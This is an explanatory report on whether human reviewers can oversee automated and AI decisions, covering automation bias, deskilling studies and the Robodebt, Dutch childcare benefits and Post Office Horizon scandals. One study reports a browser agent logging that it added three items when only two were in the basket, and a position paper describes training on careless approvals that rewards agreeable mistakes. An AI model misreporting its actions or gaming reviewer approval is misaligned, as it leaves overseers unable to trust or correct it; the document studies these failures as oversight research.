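| Errors missed if she catches 40% | 2.4 | 24 |

Over 220 working days, she would let through 88 or 528 wrong decisions with the smaller caseload, and 880 or 5,280 with the larger. She is unlikely to catch 90% of errors in a tenth of the time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too heavily on a system's advice.

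The reviewer can also introduce errors. If she wrongly changes 1% of the 396 correct proposals out of 400, she adds about four mistakes. Even if she catches 90% of the system's four errors, she removes only 3.6 on average, so the agency makes slightly more mistakes with her than without her. As a system improves, its reviewer has to wrongly overrule it less often, or her review will add more errors than it removes.

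### Attention when errors are rare

People are poor at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. He reported in 1948 that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

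Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation leaves operators to handle the situations the machine can't, but takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them to do so.

More recent work has tested people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, the code contained a "silent" defect that the check didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

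Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a drop fits the older finding that people stop looking for errors when errors are rare.

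### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, and found that both groups rejected correct algorithmic advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

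Experts can also treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it corrected less of the error, and their marks were 22% further from the objective mark than those of teachers who believed a human had given it.

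According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A person and an AI system could catch each other's mistakes and do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to check how often this happens. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

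People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people using the AI were right 69% of the time. When the same researchers tested people on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

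In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers analysed 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small subset of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that the division of labour was the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

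These averages cast serious doubt on the assumption that adding a person makes a system safer, but they don't show that agencies should remove reviewers. The experiments mostly give small and disastrous mistakes similar weight, and a reviewer who prevents one disaster may be worth a slightly lower average. An agency also has to find out whether people or the system do its particular task better, which requires someone to keep doing the task without the system.

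### Judges and social workers

Officials don't always defer to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge received risk-assessment recommendations in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have reduced it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that these aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

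The strongest favourable result comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Access reduced child injuries by 29% and also reduced surveillance of Black children. The workers did not simply follow the algorithm's scores, and notes from their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other relevant information. In a later version of the paper, the researchers estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

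Officials can also respond to advice in unexpected ways. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, to direct more effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the intended way.

In all these studies, officials made the decisions and the system only advised them, which is the lowest degree of delegation. The child protection workers also discussed each case, so their success is weak evidence of how well a caseworker would do with 72 seconds to approve a finished decision.

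### Losing the skill to judge

The meta-analysis suggests one reason why deskilling matters for oversight. A caseworker who starts out better than the system, like the people identifying birds, may improve its results. If she loses practice, she may make them worse, like the people judging hotel reviews, even though her job description hasn't changed.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI detection tools in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tools arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

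The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so other differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of it. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

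A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the hospitals removed it. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the final rate was about the same as at the start.

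The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence in some ways, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But its margin of error allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to roughly 23%, so it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

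The loss of skill also has to be weighed against what the tools add. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Patients may benefit overall as long as the AI is working, but the lost skill matters when the AI fails or when a doctor has to recognise that it is wrong.

Neither study covers a case like the benefits agency, where nobody has worked out an entitlement by hand for years and new staff never learned how. The doctors missed some growths after three months, but they still knew how to perform a colonoscopy.

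### Relying on the system's own account

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. If the caseworker's screen shows only "income confirmed by tax record", she can't discover that the record belongs to somebody else, however careful and skilled she is.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues observed this problem with an AI agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In one task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. In another task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong result.

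The researchers then designed an interface that showed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the test shows that a clearer explanation can increase trust without helping people catch meaningfully more errors.

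### How weak oversight could shape the next system

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who supervise AI agents have to follow long, fast-changing records and approve one action after another, so these supervisors get tired, approve with less thought and lose practice at the underlying work. This makes them worse at the oversight that is supposed to keep the agent safe.

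The paper also describes a feedback loop that could carry the damage into later systems. A tired caseworker approves a plan because the explanation reads well. The developer counts her approval as a success and uses it to train the next version. That version produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to approve without checking. Her approvals then become an even less reliable guide to what the agent should do. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and people approve things that are wrong.

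Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and have not measured the whole process. Parts of it are plausible, since users in the study of Claude conversations gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average ratings. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against known correct answers before using them in training.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. The coding experiment partly supports both sides. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. But people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.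 This suggests that people can improve when they learn which errors they missed, but that experience with agents isn't enough by itself.

Another objection is that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper argues that systems aligned well enough for that don't exist yet, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable mistakes. The objection is harder to dismiss for routine decisions, because the meta-analyses found that a reviewer who is worse than the system tends to lower its accuracy. The meta-analyses provide little evidence about the failures that alignment researchers worry about, because their averages don't show who would notice a system pursuing the wrong goal.

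### Designs that improve review

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend using several together. A reviewer could record her own decision before seeing the agent's. Developers could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, or group related actions so the reviewer can check them together. Employers could plant known errors, have staff handle some cases without AI, and rotate people between tasks. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

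Making a judgement before seeing an algorithm's advice may not be enough to keep that judgement independent. In the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made a first prediction before they saw any algorithmic advice. Those who then received advice every time gradually learned to imitate the algorithm in their first predictions. People who received advice only when it was more likely to help made more accurate predictions and responded more to the advice.

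Planting errors makes mistakes less rare and shows whether the reviewer is catching them. Suppose the agency adds 16 wrong proposals to the caseworker's daily 400. She now sees about 20 errors a day instead of four, and reviewing the added proposals takes 19 minutes at 72 seconds each. After 20 days, the agency can use the 320 planted errors to estimate her detection rate to within about five percentage points. Airports use a similar method when they add fake images of weapons to luggage scans.

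Testing reviewers with planted errors only works if those errors resemble real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff. A reviewer who fears a bad score might start rejecting correct proposals to be safe.

An agency could also save time by reviewing only doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 audits of patient records, sending some to a human reviewer and accepting the rest automatically. Two models were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. The researchers work at Scale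 AI, a company that sells AI evaluation services.

Selective review works only if the system or another check can identify the system's likely mistakes. It also may not free up enough time. If the caseworker reviews 30% of 4,000 proposals, she has only 24 seconds for each.

A second AI system can sometimes help with this. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The researchers counted errors caught by someone other than whoever made them. The person's catches made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and the lead agent's made up 18%, 25% and 22%. In the third experiment, the person mistakenly said that the team had not collected any data yet, and the lead agent checked the files and corrected the mistake.

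The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical and scientific sense. This is a good reason to use both, but most benefits offices have less time and expertise than a team of scientists running an experiment. A second model may also share the first one's mistakes, even if another company made it.

### When oversight is real

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, the caseworker's signature is very little evidence of effective oversight. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the researcher Ben Green has questioned whether people can provide the oversight such rules require.

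The caseworker's review can protect the woman on housing benefit only if the caseworker can work out the payment herself. She needs the payslips or the original tax record as well as the system's summary, and she must be free to overrule the system without missing a target. She also needs regular feedback on the errors she misses. If the agency has never tested her with known errors, it doesn't know whether she catches 90% of errors or 40%.

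Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so checking 4,000 cases a day requires 84 people. An agency that bought the system to save labour is unlikely to employ that many.

It could instead have one caseworker redo 40 randomly chosen cases a day without seeing the system's answers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, from correcting individual decisions as they happen. At a 1% error rate, she would examine about 88 wrong decisions a year, perhaps enough to discover that the system confuses people with the same name. She would also stay in practice. But nearly 40 wrong letters would still go out every day, and the people who received them would have to find someone able and willing to correct them.

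## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Post Office Horizon

In Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, many thousands of people received wrong demands for money and spent years looking for someone able and willing to correct the errors. The software differed in each case. Robodebt did simple arithmetic on tax records. The Dutch tax office used, among other methods, a model trained on past cases to select whom to check. Horizon was an accounting program for post offices and involved no AI.

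### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight, so someone who loses all her shifts for two weeks gets help during that time.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared the scheme with earlier practice. According to its overview, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times in *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had long checked the earnings people reported against annual pay figures from the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required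 the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

Robodebt removed most of these steps. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and at first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years. The department asked each person to go online and explain the difference between the two sets of figures. If they didn't reply, or agreed that the annual figure was right, the software used income averaging, which divided their pay evenly among the fortnights in the period their employer had given and treated these invented amounts as their real income.

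Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the financial year, at 2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and spends the second half on benefit, earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100. (The real rules are more complicated.)

| Dollars per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
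|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | 2,000 | 0 |
| Pay after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | not claimed | 50 |

She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit. Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars of income in each of those fortnights, so she appears to have received 450 dollars too much each time, or 5,850 dollars in total. With the 10% penalty that the department usually added, her bill comes to 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing. The mistake doesn't cancel out over the year, because she wasn't claiming benefit in the half when averaging made her pay look too low.

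If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers had to report only the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for people without regular full-time work and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

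#### The reversed burden of proof

Officials previously had to find evidence of a debt, but under Robodebt people had to find evidence against it, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, since the planned savings depended on using fewer staff. They sent letters to old addresses, or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Only about 40% of people responded during the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who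 had gone through the online system.

Replying didn't always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the correct total for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either, so it was hard for anyone to see what had gone wrong.

#### What officials knew

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and its policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told the two responsible ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. One of them, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

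Within two weeks, a draft for cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and claimed, falsely according to the Royal Commission, that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The government expected the package of measures to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through Robodebt. To make averaging legal, Parliament would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which the commission thinks would certainly have met opposition.

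From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many obviously wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced errors. Colleen Taylor, a department employee, raised concerns internally that year. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

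The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened his own inquiry. Social Services gave him new legal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort", though the advice cited no statute or court case. Officials left out the 2014 advice until he pressed them for it, then told him that the scheme had since changed to let people correct their income. The original plan had already included that opportunity. In April 2017, he reported that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal.

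People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts as the tribunal directed, but it didn't appeal, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method wasn't permissible. Officials never asked the firm to finish the draft, and they didn't act on it.

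#### How it ended

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the government's lawyers suggested asking for advice from the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser below the Attorney-General. He advised in September that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government settled the second case in November by accepting a court declaration to that effect, and announced it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

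Justice Beach of the Federal Court stated in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose properly calculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered. There are also many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way.

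The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further 112 million dollars in a 2021 settlement. Documents that the Royal Commission made public then allowed the claimants to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement with another 475 million dollars in compensation. People who had repaid money can take a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving any loss, or apply for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, the claimants' lawyers expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin the individual ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

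Nobody has gone to prison over Robodebt. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. An official inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head should have stayed out of that decision because he was closely associated with one of the six. A deputy led a new investigation from April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

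The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. The Royal Commission had taken a different view of at least one of them, Catherine Halbert, finding that she also knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

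### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. Before 2005, much of the public support went through municipalities and employers. A new law gave the money to parents and made them responsible for accounting for it. The benefits office of the national Tax Administration pays monthly advances based on a parent's estimates of income and hours of care, then works out the correct amount after the year ends.

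In 2013, Dutch news media reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits before going home. Politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud. The benefits office responded with software and with a team of investigators who looked for childcare agencies that might be organising fraud.

#### The risk model and the group investigations

The software, known as the risk classification model, gave each application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of the indicators it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who could ask the parent for contracts, invoices and bank statements. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official saw a high score but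 not the reasons for it.

The model therefore selected which families to check, and officials decided what to do next. An official who found nothing wrong could let the payments continue. But she started with a family the software had flagged as suspicious, and a family with imperfect paperwork could lose its whole benefit.

Many other families came under suspicion without the model. The investigators' best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014, the office stopped payments to around 300 families who used the agency, before establishing whether any particular family had done anything wrong. A parliamentary committee later found that officials in such cases had assumed 80% of the parents were cheating.

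#### Full recovery for small errors

The law required parents to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid all of her share, the office decided that she wasn't entitled to any benefit for that year and had to return the whole amount.

For example, suppose a year of childcare costs 12,000 euros, and the benefit covers 10,000 of it. The mother should pay the other 2,000, but can prove only 1,500. A proportional reduction would take back five-sixths of the missing 500 euros, or about 417, because the benefit covers five-sixths of the cost. Under the office's reading, she had to repay all 10,000. After three such years, she owed 30,000 euros because of 1,500 in total missing payments.

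This rule applied to honest mistakes, such as a missing signature or contract, as well as fraud. If the office decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused her a repayment plan based on what she could afford. It took money from her other benefits and tax refunds, and bailiffs could seize her property or part of her wages. Parents lost jobs, homes and relationships.

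#### Who could object

A parent could object to the office, then go to a district court, and then appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government. The office often took far longer to decide objections than the law allowed, and payments could stay frozen in the meantime. It didn't always give the courts all the relevant documents. In 2019, some parents finally received their files and found many pages blacked out.

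The Council of State agreed for years that the law required full recovery. On 23 October 2019, it ruled instead that the office could take the circumstances into account and recover a smaller amount, although Parliament hadn't changed the law. In a review of its own cases two years later, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

Officials had known about serious problems well before that. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, concluded in a memo about CAF 11 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Not power play but fair play"), a report on 232 of the families. He also recommended compensation, but the families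 waited more than two years for it.

#### Nationality

The Dutch data protection authority investigated the use of nationality separately and reported in July 2020 that the benefits office had broken the law in several ways. The office should have deleted records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality in its searches for organised fraud and as an indicator in the risk model.

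The office defended the indicator by pointing out that some foreign nationals aren't entitled to the benefit. But their entitlement depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, so the office could have checked residence status instead. The authority concluded that using nationality in this way was discriminatory. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 and has since abandoned the model. In December 2021, the authority fined the Tax Administration 2.75 million euros. In 2022, it fined the administration another 3.7 million euros for keeping a secret list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Some of them had done nothing wrong, and many didn't know they were listed.

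These findings establish that the model discriminated, but not how many of the families who had to repay money came to the office's attention through the model, since others came through group investigations, tips or routine checks.

#### The government's resignation and the parliamentary inquiry

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven families, kept bringing cases, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published their findings. Pieter Omtzigt, from a governing party, and Renske Leijten, from the opposition, asked hundreds of questions in parliament, which the ministry often answered late or incompletely. In November 2019, an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the handling of CAF 11. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible, resigned the next month.

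A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament, the Tax Administration and the administrative courts. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the Tax Administration, despite a complaint from the finance ministry. Mark Rutte's government resigned a week later, on 15 January, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won the election, and he remained prime minister.

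A second parliamentary committee then held a full inquiry, with stronger legal powers, into fraud policy from the 1990s onwards. It published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") on 26 February 2024. The committee held all three branches of the state responsible. It found that parliament had passed harsh laws without considering their effects on individuals, the government had put savings and fraud control ahead of people's rights, and the courts had failed to protect them. The committee warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

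#### Compensation

In December 2020, the Dutch government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent who had suffered from the strict approach to childcare benefits. It also cancelled debts they owed to public bodies and took over many of their private debts. Their children receive between 2,000 and 10,000 euros, depending on age. The scheme covers benefit years from 2005 to 2019, so some parents had waited 15 years.

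Roughly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the government had recognised a little over 40,000 as victims. Many of them received the 30,000 euros fairly quickly. Parents who had lost more faced a second assessment, which has taken years, partly because the state had to reconstruct events from incomplete files. In early 2020, the government set aside about half a billion euros for compensation. Within two years the estimated cost had passed 5 billion, and it has kept rising.

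Authorities removed more than 2,000 children of affected parents from home and placed them in foster care or institutions. Many affected families had already been in difficulty. The national statistics office compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the recoveries had, on average, made child protection measures more likely. This doesn't rule out that the debts led to a removal in particular families.

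### Post Office Horizon

Most British post offices are small shops run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who work under contract to the Post Office. Until the late 1990s, most of them balanced their books on paper each week. When the figures didn't match, they could look through the slips for the mistake.

The state-owned Post Office began to replace paper accounts with Horizon in 1999. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money a branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If Horizon calculated £30,000 and she counted £27,000, she had a shortfall of £3,000. A shortfall could come from theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in Horizon, and the screen looked the same in each case.

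#### How Horizon created false shortfalls

One Horizon fault became known after an incident in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. A subpostmistress recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so she pressed the key three more times, and each press recorded another £8,000. Horizon showed £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu, the company that built and ran the system, later traced the same fault in dozens of other branches, going back about five years.

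Subpostmasters also had no way of knowing that Fujitsu's engineers could remotely add or change transactions in their accounts, sometimes without leaving a trace visible to the subpostmaster. The engineers often did this to repair errors, but it meant that subpostmasters weren't the only people who could have altered their figures. The Post Office denied for years that remote access was possible.

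The contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated any shortfall as their debt unless they could prove otherwise. They could see only some of the data, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. Subpostmasters had to confirm that the accounts were correct before they could open for the next accounting period. Many paid the difference from their savings. Others confirmed figures they knew to be wrong while they looked for the cause, which the Post Office regarded as the crime of false accounting.

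Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office eventually demanded about £36,000 from her. She remortgaged her house and pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Lee Castleton, in Yorkshire, repeatedly called for help before the Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

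#### Prosecutions and the presumption about computers

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, and public prosecutors brought the rest. Any organisation in England and Wales can bring a criminal prosecution, so the Post Office was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the cases it brought.

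A legal presumption made these cases harder to defend. From 1984, English law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, recommended dropping this rule because it considered the rule burdensome and believed most computer errors were obvious or came from bad data entry. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely do this, because the error records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

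Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and Horizon creates a serious false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000 accounts, a rate invented for illustration. Horizon would be right 99.99% of the time, but with 624,000 accounts a year, it would create about 62 false shortfalls annually, or about 1,000 in 16 years. The presumption that Horizon was working correctly would be right for nearly every account, but could still be wrong for a large share of the people in court, because prosecutors picked out the accounts with shortfalls.

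In 2010, Seema Misra, a subpostmistress from Surrey, asked for Horizon's records to show that the system was at fault. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

#### What the Post Office knew

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors from the beginning. In July 2013, independent accountants hired by the Post Office reported that the Post Office had told them of two faults affecting 76 branches. The same month, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had known of faults in Horizon and hadn't disclosed them in his evidence to the courts. Clarke advised that the Post Office could no longer use him as a witness and had to consider telling people it had already successfully prosecuted.

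The Post Office soon stopped most of its prosecutions, but it didn't tell Misra or the other defendants about Clarke's advice. It kept assuring MPs and journalists that Horizon was reliable. The defendants' lawyers received the advice only in 2020, during their appeals.

#### The 2019 judgment and the 2024 Act

Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, organised 555 people to sue the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser gave his main judgment on the software in *Bates v Post Office* on 16 December 2019. He found that the first version of Horizon was not at all robust, that faults in both main versions had created false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. He compared the Post Office's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

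The Post Office had settled the case a few days earlier for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who had paid for the lawsuit took most of it, which left the claimants about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each.

The judgment didn't overturn any convictions. People had to appeal individually, and many were too afraid or exhausted to go back to court. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra, and held that the prosecutions had been an affront to the public conscience. It dismissed three other appeals because the evidence in those cases hadn't depended on Horizon. By the end of 2023, courts had cleared only about 100 people.

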